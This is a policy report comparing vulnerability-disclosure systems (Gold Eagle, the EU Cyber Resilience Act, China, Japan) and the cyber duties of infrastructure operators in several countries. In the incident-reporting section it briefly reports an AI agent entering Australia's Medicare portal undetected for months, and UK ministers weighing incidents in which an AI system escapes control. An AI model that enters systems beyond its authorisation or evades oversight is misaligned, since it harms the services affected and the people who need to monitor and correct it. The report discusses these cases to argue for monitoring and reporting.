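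Published accounts disagree on how Gold Eagle connects to VINCE. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes Gold Eagle as collecting AI-generated reports in bulk, removing duplicates, ranking the rest and sending selected flaws to VINCE, where coordinators contact the makers. Another law firm, Steptoe, gives the opposite order, in which anyone reports to VINCE and VINCE refers the flaw to Gold Eagle. CISA's August guidance, as Wiley Rein quotes it, fits the first account better, because it describes Gold Eagle as taking in AI-enabled reports at scale and tells finders to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure. All these descriptions predate the September change of platform to VINCE-NT, so it is unclear whether the sequence still applies.

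Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at launch, the government had not explained who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Some infrastructure sectors are connected through existing bodies, such as WaterISAC, which American water utilities use to share threat information. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* announced that the organisation takes part and will pass on information relevant to water systems. WaterISAC members can also apply to join Gold Eagle directly.

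### The dispute over Gold Eagle

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked security specialists whether the clearinghouse would achieve much. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for it because he thought the private sector already does the job well and Congress gave the public part to CISA. The Trump administration had cut CISA's staff and ended an important forum for working with companies, so Stamos wanted the administration to rehire staff and rebuild CISA's relationships with companies rather than recreate them elsewhere.

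Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, was more hopeful. She thought a clearinghouse could do real good if it validated findings before they reached software maintainers, removed duplicates and sent each fix to everyone affected. But she doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts, and warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. She also thought Gold Eagle could coordinate scanning only among its own members, since other researchers will scan whatever they like, and that coordinating government agencies' scans was a more realistic aim.

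Suppose a hypothetical coordinator receives 600 reports a month and each analyst can close 30. Twenty analysts can keep up, but fifteen close only 450, so the backlog grows by 150 a month and reaches 1,800 after a year, or four months' work for the whole team. If software identifies a third of the reports as duplicates, only 400 a month are left to read, which fifteen analysts can manage. Removing duplicates may therefore be the most valuable thing Gold Eagle does, provided the software rarely discards a report of a real flaw.

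Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, thought the worry about validation was somewhat out of date, because organisations have learned to use models such as Mythos to separate real flaws from false ones. He saw the government's role as coming later, in telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it. An operator that cannot patch a custom-built industrial system needs to know how else to reduce the risk, and the government often knows which hackers are interested in which industries. This help may be more useful to a water utility than another scan.

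The government justifies its role by its scale and the help it can give weaker organisations. CISA presents Gold Eagle as a supplement to private efforts, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. In the same article, Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, argued that small operators and local governments would gain most because they lack the means to find and understand new flaws themselves. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US immigration agency, replied that companies may withhold reports of unpatched flaws until they know what legal protection they would have.

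Stamos's claim about the private sector is most convincing for large software makers. IBM and Red Hat have launched a coordination hub called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has launched Akrites, and Lorenc's company has launched Athena. These hubs may serve widely used software well, but none of their founders specialises in the equipment that runs pumps and turbines. Stamos's preference for CISA is harder to dispute. Moussouris likewise pointed out that researchers and makers have trusted CERT/CC for decades, and that the Treasury has neither the relationships nor the mission. The Treasury was chosen partly because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but that does little to help hospitals.

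The move to VINCE-NT partly resolves the complaint about who is in charge, because CISA now owns the platform. Moussouris's question about staff now applies to CISA's own disclosure team, at an agency that has lost many people. Moussouris asked the government to record a baseline so that outsiders could later measure whether Gold Eagle had helped. Useful figures would include the number of reports received, the share that were duplicates, and the days from report to patch.

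### The EU: makers must report flaws under attack

The American system receives only voluntary reports, but the European Union makes some mandatory under its Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, from baby monitors to firewalls. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available.

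Each report goes through one online platform to a national incident response team and, at the same time, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users. The duty covers products already on the market and foreign makers that sell in the EU. An American company that sells a firewall there must therefore tell a European response team within a day if the firewall comes under attack, although no general American law requires it to tell CISA. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small firms do not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

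The trigger for reporting is narrow, which should help the platform cope with a surge. A maker that uses AI to find 500 flaws in its own code must report one only if there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it. If Google's count of about 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month is anywhere near the true number, a small team can read every report. The drawback, as with CISA's exploited list, is that the state hears of a flaw only after an attack. The platform is not quite three months old, too new to show whether it leads to quicker patches.

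Reporting a vulnerability informs the authorities, but the maker still has to write the patch. From 11 December 2027, when its main duties begin, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and free of charge for as long as they support the product, which in most cases means at least five years. This duty may matter more to operators than the reporting rule, because many makers of industrial equipment have been slow to patch products they no longer sell.

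### China: makers must report every flaw within two days

Under Chinese rules that took effect on 1 September 2021, a maker of network products must report any vulnerability in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Finders may not normally publish a flaw before a patch is available, and they may not publish tools for exploiting it. They also may not share details of an undisclosed flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker.

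In November 2021, researchers at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component in a vast number of programs, and reported it to the Apache project volunteers who maintain it. This followed ordinary coordinated disclosure practice, but the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information because the company had not told the ministry promptly. The formal two-day duty applies to makers, and Alibaba had not made Log4j, so the penalty showed finders that the government expected them to report flaws to it as well.

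The rule helps defence because the ministry learns of flaws long before an attack and can warn Chinese operators. But the state may also use those flaws in its own attacks. In 2023, researchers for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that the ministry's reports go to a national response team and from there to bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage abroad. They did not prove that any particular reported flaw became a weapon. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, though other causes, such as larger budgets and better researchers, could also explain the increase.

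A surge in AI-found flaws would strain the Chinese rule more than the European one. If every such flaw must be reported within two days, the ministry would receive a large number of reports, most of them low-risk. Makers would also have to write the reports during those two days, when their engineers could be working on patches.

### Japan: ministers may ask for a fix

Japan has had a voluntary system for reporting vulnerabilities since 2004. Finders report to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, which checks the report and passes it to JPCERT/CC, an independent response team that contacts the makers of the affected products. In July 2026 JPCERT/CC joined CISA, the NSA and the British and Dutch cyber security centres in issuing guidance on how makers should set up coordinated disclosure, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity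 Clearinghouse*.

One of the active cyber defence laws of 2025 lets the government tell makers about vulnerabilities it learns of in products that important computers depend on, such as the computers of government bodies and core infrastructure operators. The minister responsible for the maker's industry can then ask the maker to take the measures needed to prevent harm. Parliament gave the government until November 2026 to bring the power into force, so there is hardly any record of its use yet.

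A minister's request carries no fine, and a foreign maker with a small business in Japan could decline it. Japanese companies, however, tend to take such requests seriously even when the law does not compel them. Requests can help makers decide which flaws to patch first, which reporting rules do not do. If a maker has 300 known flaws and time to patch 50, a minister can identify the ones that endanger the power grid, since the maker may have no way of knowing which they are.

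| Jurisdiction | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | If the maker does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anyone, voluntarily | Any vulnerability | None | CISA may publish the flaw, from 45 days after trying to make contact |
| European Union | Makers, by law | Vulnerabilities under attack | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report after the remedy | Fines |
| China | Makers, by law | All vulnerabilities in their products | Two days | Penalties under the cybersecurity laws |
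| Japan | Anyone, voluntarily | Any vulnerability | None | A minister may ask for a fix |

### The risk of one central store

All these systems collect descriptions of flaws that have no patch yet. Moussouris called such a collection a "juicy target", since a thief could get in one break-in what would otherwise require breaking into more than a thousand software projects. In a smaller case, Mozilla disclosed in 2015 that an intruder had taken over a privileged user's account in its bug database and read 185 confidential entries, 53 of them severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla believed that the intruder had used one of them to attack Firefox users. The intruder needed only one password, which the user had reused on another website.

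Attackers have also breached CISA. In January 2024 they used flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software to break into a CISA system that held chemical companies' security assessments. CISA had warned other organisations about those flaws the same month. It found no evidence that the attackers had taken data, but it now hosts the national platform for unpatched flaws, which will attract much stronger attacks. AI makes theft from such a platform more dangerous, because a thief could use a model to turn many stolen reports into exploits before the makers have finished their patches.

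Legal structure can reduce the related danger that whoever holds the reports misuses them. K&L Gates thought the government had deliberately based Gold Eagle's pipeline at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. As a federally funded research centre, the institute must stay independent and generally may not compete with private companies, so companies can entrust secrets to it with some confidence. Less than two months after K&L Gates published that analysis, CISA moved the disclosure platform in-house. CISA's staff can coordinate better with their colleagues, but makers that distrust the government no longer have an independent intermediary.

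European lawmakers argued about the same risk before they passed the Cyber Resilience Act. In October 2023 dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that the reporting duty would give many government bodies access to unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or governments could use. Under the final text, the national team that first receives a report can delay passing it to its counterparts in exceptional cases, for example while coordinated disclosure is under way. In the most sensitive cases even ENISA receives only an outline at first. The risk is also smaller because makers must report only flaws that attackers are exploiting. At least one attacker therefore already knows each of these flaws, although a thief could still pass them to many more.

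The problem is harder for Gold Eagle because it aims to collect flaws before anyone exploits them, so a theft would give attackers entirely new material. At the launch, officials were still building a way to distribute flaws to participants without leaks. The safest design would probably store as little as possible for as short a time as possible, for instance by keeping a brief fingerprint of each flaw to spot duplicates and leaving the technical details with the maker. But analysts cannot validate or rank a flaw without those details.

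### When a state keeps a flaw secret

Governments also find vulnerabilities themselves, and some of these never enter any disclosure system. An intelligence service can use an unpatched flaw to read an adversary's messages or disable its weapons, but while it keeps the flaw secret, the same product remains open to attack at home. In one notorious case, the NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years. Hackers obtained the NSA's exploit, called EternalBlue, and published it in April 2017. In May, attackers whom the US government later identified as North Korean used it in the WannaCry malware, which disrupted hospitals across England.

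Microsoft had released a patch in March, apparently after a warning from the NSA. The affected hospitals had not installed it or were running versions of Windows too old to receive it. Slow installation was therefore to blame as well as the NSA's secrecy, although five more years' notice would have given hospitals a much better chance to replace their old systems.

The US government decides whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in November 2017. An agency that discovers or acquires a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies within one working day. They have five working days to object or claim an interest. If agencies disagree and can't settle the matter through discussion, an interagency board votes. Its members weigh how widely people use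 the product, how badly an attack could hurt them and how likely others are to find the flaw against its value for intelligence, military operations or law enforcement. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government should tell the product's maker within seven working days where possible. If the board decides to keep it secret, it reviews that decision every year.

The results are mostly secret. A report made public in early 2025 showed that the government had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 financial year, ten of which it had withheld in earlier years, but gave no figure for how many it still held. The process also exempts some flaws, such as those obtained from a foreign partner under a promise of secrecy. The United Kingdom has a similar procedure, published by GCHQ in 2018, with a presumption in favour of disclosure. China has published nothing comparable.

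In September 2026, *After the Flood* (Daniel 2026), by Michael Daniel and the cyber conflict scholar Jason Healey, argued that the coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities requires changes to the American process for handling them. Daniel ran cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House and publicly defended the government's handling of such flaws in 2014. He and Healey recall that the need for a procedure arose because the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers.

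A committee can debate a few dozen flaws a year one at a time. If an agency's models find a few thousand, the agency needs general rules, such as automatic disclosure of flaws in whole classes of product, with debate only about exceptions.

AI also changes the odds that a flaw an agency keeps secret will stay secret. If somebody else has a 5 percent chance of finding a given flaw in any one year, an agency that keeps it for a year will probably remain the only one to know. If better tools raise the chance to 5 percent a month, the probability that somebody else finds it within the year is about 46 percent. Better tools also make each flaw easier to replace, so an agency loses less by disclosing one. Both changes favour telling makers about flaws sooner and more often, especially flaws in products that run critical infrastructure.

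A serious argument against disclosure is that makers are already short of people to write patches, and an agency that sent them 2,000 flaws at once would add to the surge of reports. Some of those flaws would be in old industrial controllers that nobody will ever patch, where publication would help attackers and leave operators no safer. A new process would need to pace its disclosures and tell operators privately how to shield equipment that has no patch. In their December warning about cryptography, the agencies already took a course between secrecy and full disclosure by announcing that weaknesses existed without naming the algorithms.

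## Legal duties and orders imposed on operators

Laws on vulnerability reporting mostly apply to product makers, while other laws cover the operators who have to install the patches. These laws specify which operators they cover, what precautions those operators must take, and which incidents they must report. In some countries, they also let an official order an operator to make a particular fix.

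### Which operators the law covers

The EU's NIS2 Directive covers organisations in 18 sectors, normally those with at least 50 staff or with a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. A few kinds of business, such as telephone networks, are covered whatever their size. Companies must work out for themselves whether the rules apply and then register. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. Germany's law took effect more than a year late, on 6 December 2025, and raised the number of regulated organisations there from about 4,500 to about 29,500. Germany applies stricter rules to large facilities, usually those that serve at least 500,000 people.

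Japan's duties began on 1 October 2026 and apply to companies that ministers had already individually designated under an economic security law, in fields such as electricity, gas, telecommunications and finance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan’s Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025). There are roughly 250 of these companies, few enough for officials to know each one, but attackers can also look for a way in through companies that are not on the list. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) predicts that attackers will turn to foreign subsidiaries, suppliers outside the scheme and individual employees, so the total number of attacks will not fall. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, but its forecast is consistent with the attack on the hospital supplier Synnovis.

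The British government drew the same lesson from Synnovis. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill keeps the existing sectors and adds data centres and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. It also lets regulators designate critical suppliers. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives the government's examples, which are firms that provide diagnostics to the health service or chemicals to water companies. The Bill also covers companies that remotely control the electricity use of smart appliances, such as car chargers, once they control 300 megawatts in total, about the output of a modest power station.

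Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers assets by type, from ports to payment systems, and applies to whoever is responsible for each one. The minister can also declare an asset a "system of national significance", which brings extra duties such as cyber exercises and vulnerability assessments. Ministers have declared more than 200 such systems.

Every method leaves out many small operators. A water company with 40 employees and modest revenue usually falls outside NIS2, although AI tools make it easier to attack many such companies at once. If the law covered them all, thousands of organisations with no security staff would have to comply, and regulators would have to check them.

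### Precautions before an attack

Most of these laws require a result and leave the method to the operator. British operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and regulators interpret the phrase for their own sectors, according to the UK government's *Power to direct regulators*. A fixed list of controls would go out of date and might not suit both a hospital and a gas pipeline. But a vague duty is hard to enforce, because a regulator must argue about what was proportionate before it can object to a lapse such as a firewall left unpatched for eight months.

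NIS2 lists ten kinds of measure that every covered organisation needs, including incident handling, backups, supplier security, vulnerability handling, and multi-factor authentication where appropriate. It sets no deadline for installing a patch. Senior managers must approve and supervise these measures. In Germany, operators of the largest facilities must also run systems that detect attacks and prove every three years that they comply.

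Australia requires many operators to keep a written risk management programme that covers cyberattacks, disloyal staff, supply chains, and physical and natural hazards. The board must approve an annual report on it. For the cyber part, the operator picks one of several recognised frameworks. One of these, the Australian Signals Directorate's Essential Eight, calls for internet-facing services to be patched within 48 hours if the flaw is critical or a working exploit exists. Operators that choose this framework in effect accept that deadline, which was demanding even before AI increased the number of flaws with a working exploit.

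Japan requires designated operators to tell the government which important systems they use. They have six months from 1 October 2026 to register the systems they already had. When someone finds a flaw in a controller model, officials with a complete register can immediately identify and warn the power companies that own one, though registration does not itself make a system safer. The register will be useful only if it is accurate, which nobody can judge before the first round of registration closes in spring 2027.

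### What operators must report, and how fast

| Regime | First report due | Later reports | Who can order a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, including Germany | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report within a month | National authority (BSI in Germany) |
| UK, current law | 72 hours | None fixed in hours | Sector regulator, through an enforcement notice |
| UK, under the bill | 24 hours | 72 hours | Sector regulator; a minister for national security threats |
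| Australia | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 | Written record after an oral report | Home Affairs, with the minister's authorisation |
| Japan | Set by ministerial ordinance | Set by ministerial ordinance | Ministers can enforce registration and reporting |
| Singapore | 2 hours | Fuller details later | Commissioner of Cybersecurity |
| China | 1 hour for serious incidents | Updates and a final review | Regulators and police |
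| US pipelines | 24 hours | None fixed | Transportation Security Administration |
| US bulk power grid | 1 hour | Updates as facts emerge | Energy Secretary, in a declared emergency |

The deadlines differ widely but matter less than they seem to, because each starts only when the operator becomes aware of the incident. Even with a one-hour deadline, the authorities would have heard about the Littleton incident some 300 days late. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks made the same criticism of British plans for AI incidents. An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose it. Baker wants reporting duties to be combined with monitoring of AI agents while they run. Germany's requirement for detection systems may therefore do more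 for early warning than the 24-hour deadline.

Deciding which incidents operators must report is harder. British operators now have to report only incidents that have significantly disrupted their service. A hospital need not tell its regulator that criminals have entered its network if they have not yet locked it. The bill would extend the duty to incidents that could have a significant impact, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. Operators would notify the National Cyber Security Centre at the same time as the regulator. The wider duty would cover an intrusion like the one at Littleton, which disrupted nothing.

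The "could have had" wording could also produce a flood of reports, since almost any malicious program on the right computer could have caused harm. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, proposed an amendment in the UK Parliament that would replace it with a test of likelihood for data centres. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that in September the government instead widened the kinds of data that a company must consider when deciding whether to report. The narrower wording seems better while AI tools are probing everyone, because analysts may take longer to reach the serious reports if most concern attacks that came to nothing.

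The bill would also make data centres and digital and managed service providers warn customers whom an incident has probably harmed. Such a warning helps a hospital disconnect from a compromised supplier. But it may resemble a fraudulent email, since both can include a request to change passwords, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The article draws on a survey by Exclaimer, which sells email services, in which 46 percent of British adults said they had doubted that a message was genuine. It would help if suppliers agreed a trusted channel with their customers beforehand.

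### The British bill and its amendment on AI

British operators remain under the 2018 regulations because the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is still before Parliament. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, and it moved to the Lords on 17 June 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the Commons' response on 7 December. Ministers have aligned the bill with NIS2 "where appropriate", according to the UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill impact assessment*.

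AI was added to the bill late. In February, an opposition spokesman, Ben Spencer, proposed that incident reports should state whether an AI system had failed in a way new to the sector (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in March whether the reporting criteria would capture such failures, and he pointed to the wider reporting duties already in the bill (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By October, ministers were also considering how to identify and report near misses, reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and learn from incidents in which an AI system escapes control, Narayan told the Commons (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

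The UK government tabled its amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) and consultation with industry will follow. Operators will therefore learn what they must report from those rules rather than from the amendment.

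Critics say the clause is much wider than its stated purpose. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. If an energy company used an AI model, a regulator might treat its developer as a critical supplier. Smith fears that these powers will delay British access to the best models, which defenders also need.

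The complaint about scrutiny is strong because the government added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine a new field of regulation. The complaint about reach is weaker as an argument against any such power, since a water company that lets an AI agent control its pumps depends on the agent's developer much as it depends on the maker of its controllers. The important question is how tightly the later rules define an incident and a critical supplier, and Baker raised the same doubt about the government's plans before it published the clause.

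Most of the bill will not take effect as soon as it becomes law. According to the UK government, the measures that start on the first day or in the second month include ministers' power to change the rules and to share information. The new reporting deadlines, the rules for data centres and suppliers, and the power to give directions will need secondary legislation first. The government planned to consult on these details during 2026 and promised companies time to adjust.

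### Who can order an operator to act

A direction power lets an official order an operator to install a specific patch or disconnect a specific system by a deadline. This can matter during a surge in attacks because careful operators are the first to follow guidance, and attackers look for operators that haven't followed it.

The UK government admits that it has no general power to order companies to remove a threat from their networks, even if hackers had positioned themselves there for future disruption. Regulators can serve enforcement notices, but only to punish or correct a breach of existing duties, and an operator may have broken no rule by running equipment that nobody knew was flawed.

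The bill's direction power would fill this gap for threats to national security. Ministers have told the UK Parliament that any action they direct must be necessary and proportionate. They must also consult the operator before changing a direction, if that is practicable and would not harm national security, and must put directions before Parliament, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53*. Having to show a threat to national security could slow the use of the power during a surge. A campaign by a foreign state would fit this requirement, but it is less clear that 300 flaws in ordinary office software, which criminals exploit for money, would qualify.

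In August the government proposed a different kind of order, under which ministers could make essential services stop using technology from companies they judge a national security risk (MLex, *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block*, 2026). Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, described a potential ban on buying from such vendors. Replacing equipment takes years, so such an order would do little against a sudden wave of attacks.

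Germany's BSI can order the most important organisations to take the steps needed to prevent or end an incident, and can set a deadline. For organisations in the lower category, it generally first needs evidence that they have breached their duties. If a company in the higher category ignores the BSI's orders, authorities can, as a last resort, temporarily bar its managers from their posts. NIS2 does not require the BSI to show a threat to national security, so the BSI's power would suit a surge of ordinary security flaws better than the British one.

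Australia reserves its strongest orders for serious incidents. The head of the Department of Home Affairs can direct an operator to do something or stop doing it, but only if the minister authorises it. The minister must first be satisfied that the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident and that no other regulation would work. The same part of the law also lets the state intervene directly. Under a 2024 amendment, a regulator can order an operator to fix a seriously deficient risk management programme, even before an incident occurs.

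Japan's ministers can order a designated operator to register its systems or report an incident if it fails to do so, but the new law gives them no comparable power to order it to apply a patch. Ministers can share information with operators through a council, which companies join by consent. In the first months they will have less information than they eventually expect to have, because the government's powers over communications data need not begin until November 2027.

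### The American patchwork

The United States has no general law that imposes cyber duties on operators. Each sector has its own regulator or none, and three cases show how much depends on the powers a regulator already had when a crisis came.

#### Pipelines

On 7 May 2021, criminals encrypted computers in the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They got in with the password to an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. The company shut down the pipeline for several days as a precaution, and motorists emptied filling stations across the south-east. Until then, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, had given pipeline companies only voluntary guidelines. During the 2010s, its pipeline security branch had between one and fourteen staff.

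The TSA could already issue security directives without the usual public consultation. Within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack in May 2021, it ordered about 100 pipeline companies to keep a security coordinator on call and report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, a deadline later extended to 24. A second directive in July 2021 prescribed detailed technical measures. Companies objected that some of these could not work on operational technology, and asked the TSA hundreds of times for permission to use alternatives. In July 2022 the agency rewrote the directive to require results, such as separating office networks from control networks. Companies now propose their own plans, and the TSA approves them and checks progress.

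The episode shows that a regulator with the power to issue binding orders can act within weeks, but that its first detailed order may be wrong for equipment it does not know well. Each directive lasts only a year, so the TSA has to keep renewing them. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

#### Electricity

The bulk power system has the strictest standing rules of any American sector. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the standards, and a federal commission makes them compulsory. One standard gives a company up to 35 days to assess each new patch, then another 35 days to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk. A company can therefore leave a known flaw unpatched for 70 days and still comply. Attackers in the BeyondTrust case needed at most four days. Seventy days now looks much too long for firewalls and other devices that face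 the internet, though it allows time for testing and was reasonable when exploits took experts weeks to build.

The US Energy Secretary's emergency power over the grid, which covers cyberattacks, comes from a 2015 amendment to the Federal Power Act. The Secretary can use it without notice, but only after the President has declared the emergency in writing, and each order lasts up to 15 days and can be renewed. No President made such a declaration in the law's first ten years, so the power is untested and companies would be learning how it works during an attack. An older section of the same act, which covers electricity shortages, has been used often, including in 2025 to keep coal plants open past their planned closure. It lets the Secretary keep a power station running but not order software patches.

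#### Water

American water utilities have no comparable regulator for cybersecurity. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to create a duty by reinterpreting an existing inspection requirement. Its memorandum told states to check the security of operational technology during their regular inspections of whether water systems can deliver safe water. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by two water utility associations. They argued that the EPA had imposed a new rule without the required consultation, and that neither the state inspectors nor the small utilities had the expertise or money to comply. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the agency withdrew it in October.

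Six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller that still had its factory password at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation and nobody lost water. The lawsuit can't fairly be blamed, because states inspect most systems only every three to five years and an inspector would probably not have reached Aliquippa in time. A single federal order to change factory passwords, which is free and takes minutes, might have prevented the takeover, but no agency had the power to issue one to every water utility.

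#### The 2022 reporting law

Congress tried to close the gap in incident reporting across all sectors with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The act requires covered operators to tell CISA about serious incidents within 72 hours and about ransom payments within 24 hours, but leaves CISA to define who is covered and what is serious. The duty begins only when a final rule takes effect. CISA's April 2024 draft would have covered more than 316,000 organisations, which many companies thought was far too broad. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and reset its target to May 2026. In early 2026 it still had no final rule and announced public meetings on the proposal. The table above therefore has no row for American operators in general.

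### Does compliance take staff away from patching?

The main objection to all these duties is that compliance takes time from the staff who secure the systems. Operators have a good case that the burden is real. In a 2024 ENISA survey of organisations across the EU, 89 percent expected to need more security staff to comply with NIS2. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, has said that its members' security chiefs spend 30 to 50 percent of their time on compliance. Both figures come from organisations with a reason to complain, and some of that time goes on work a good security team would do anyway. Stronger evidence comes from a 2023 US government count of 45 separate federal duties to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies.

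The staff time a duty takes depends heavily on the kind of duty. At a hypothetical utility whose only technician works 1,600 hours a year, two four-hour incident reports would take 0.5% of that time, while a 160-hour annual file of evidence for auditors would take 10%, or a month in which nobody patches. Incident reports do fall due at the worst moment, but according to Business Quarter, the first British report would need to contain little more than the name of the organisation, the service and the incident. Having to report many near misses would take more time, which is another reason to keep the reporting trigger narrow.

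It is hard to establish whether regulation makes operators safer. The UK government cites its 2020 and 2022 reviews of the 2018 regulations. The first found that the regulations were raising standards, though unevenly across sectors, and the second called them vital but out of date. Such reviews rely heavily on self-reporting by operators and regulators, and there is no comparison group of similar operators without duties. Incident counts do not help much either. The National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, but the rise could reflect more attacks, better reporting or both.

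American water utilities are a clearer example of weak enforcement. Since 2018, federal law has required those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to write an emergency plan. In May 2024 the EPA said that more than 70 percent of the utilities it had inspected since the previous September were in violation, and that some still used default passwords. The law was more reliable at getting utilities to file certificates than at improving their security. Regulators that add duties without inspectors, money or help for small utilities should expect the same result.

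The best evidence that legal orders speed up patching comes from CISA's list of exploited flaws, which civilian federal agencies have had to fix by set deadlines since 2021. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The security ratings company Bitsight found in 2024 that federal agencies were 56 percent more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines. Agencies still missed many of them, and they differ from private operators in that they have a larger budget behind them and CISA scans their systems. But the other organisations had the same list without the obligation, which suggests that the order itself made a difference.

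Unlike most other duties, this one takes little paperwork to prove compliance with, because a scan can show whether the agency has installed the patch. It also covers few enough flaws for a small utility to fix. An order to fix all high-severity flaws would have no such limit during a surge, and the objection about staff would then be correct.

Governments can also reduce the burden of the paperwork they still require. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point where a company could file one report to satisfy several EU laws, including NIS2 and the data protection rules. During a surge, a regulator could postpone audits and annual reports for a few months, which would free some technicians to patch systems.

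## Protective services, staff and reserves supplied by the state

Ordering a utility to install a patch achieves little if it has nobody to install it. Most governments therefore supply part of the defence themselves, through software that protects many networks at once, AI tools, or people. Software costs the least to extend to another operator, and the best-documented example is British.

### How a block list protects many networks

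Before a computer can reach a named website, it must look up the site's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS). Suppose a hospital uses the NCSC's protective DNS service, and a clerk there clicks a link in a fraudulent email. The clerk's computer sends the domain name in the link to a resolver, a server that finds the matching address. The resolver first checks the name against a list of domains that the NCSC believes to be malicious. If the name is on the list, the resolver withholds the address and the clerk sees a warning page. Otherwise, the resolver returns the address and the page loads as usual.

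The check also works when nobody has clicked on anything. Malicious software inside a network often needs a lookup to find the server that controls it, so refusing that lookup can cut the software off. The hospital can then use the log of refused lookups to trace the infected computer.

The NCSC compiles the blocklist from commercial, internal and public sources, according to NCSC's *Protective Domain Name Service (PDNS)*. One wrong entry would cut off a legitimate site for every user, so engineers oversee the blocking and ask organisations which domains they cannot do without. The service is free to its users. Cloudflare and the consultancy Accenture replaced Nominet as contractors in 2024.

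In 2020 the service handled 237 billion lookups and refused nearly 105 million of them, or 0.04 percent, according to Digital Journal. In 2022 it handled 810 billion and refused 11 billion, or 1.4 percent, according to the trade association techUK (2023). Refusals rose about a hundredfold in two years, but the number of malicious domains behind them rose only from nearly 160,000 to 420,000. The number of domains is a better guide to what the service catches, because one infected computer can look up the same address thousands of times a day.

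Accenture, the contractor, reports in *The National Cyber Security Centre boosts public sector safety* that the new platform has more than 8 million users and that it handled 100 billion lookups and blocked 350 million threats in its first month. The share of lookups blocked is much smaller than in 2022. These figures don't measure how many attacks would otherwise have succeeded.

The list can contain only domains that somebody has already identified, and attackers can register new ones in minutes. Software that contacts a numeric address directly bypasses the service because it makes no lookup. The service also does not stop an intruder who enters through an unpatched firewall, as at Littleton, because the victim's network makes no lookup during the entry. It may catch the intruder later if the stolen access depends on a listed domain.

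### Who may use the British service

The UK government requires central departments to use protective DNS. Councils, the emergency services, the armed forces and the National Health Service may also register, and the Department for Education's *Protective domain name service (PDNS)* describes a version for schools. The eligibility rules, which the National Cyber Security Centre last reviewed in May 2024, generally exclude private companies, so a public hospital can use the service but its private electricity supplier cannot.
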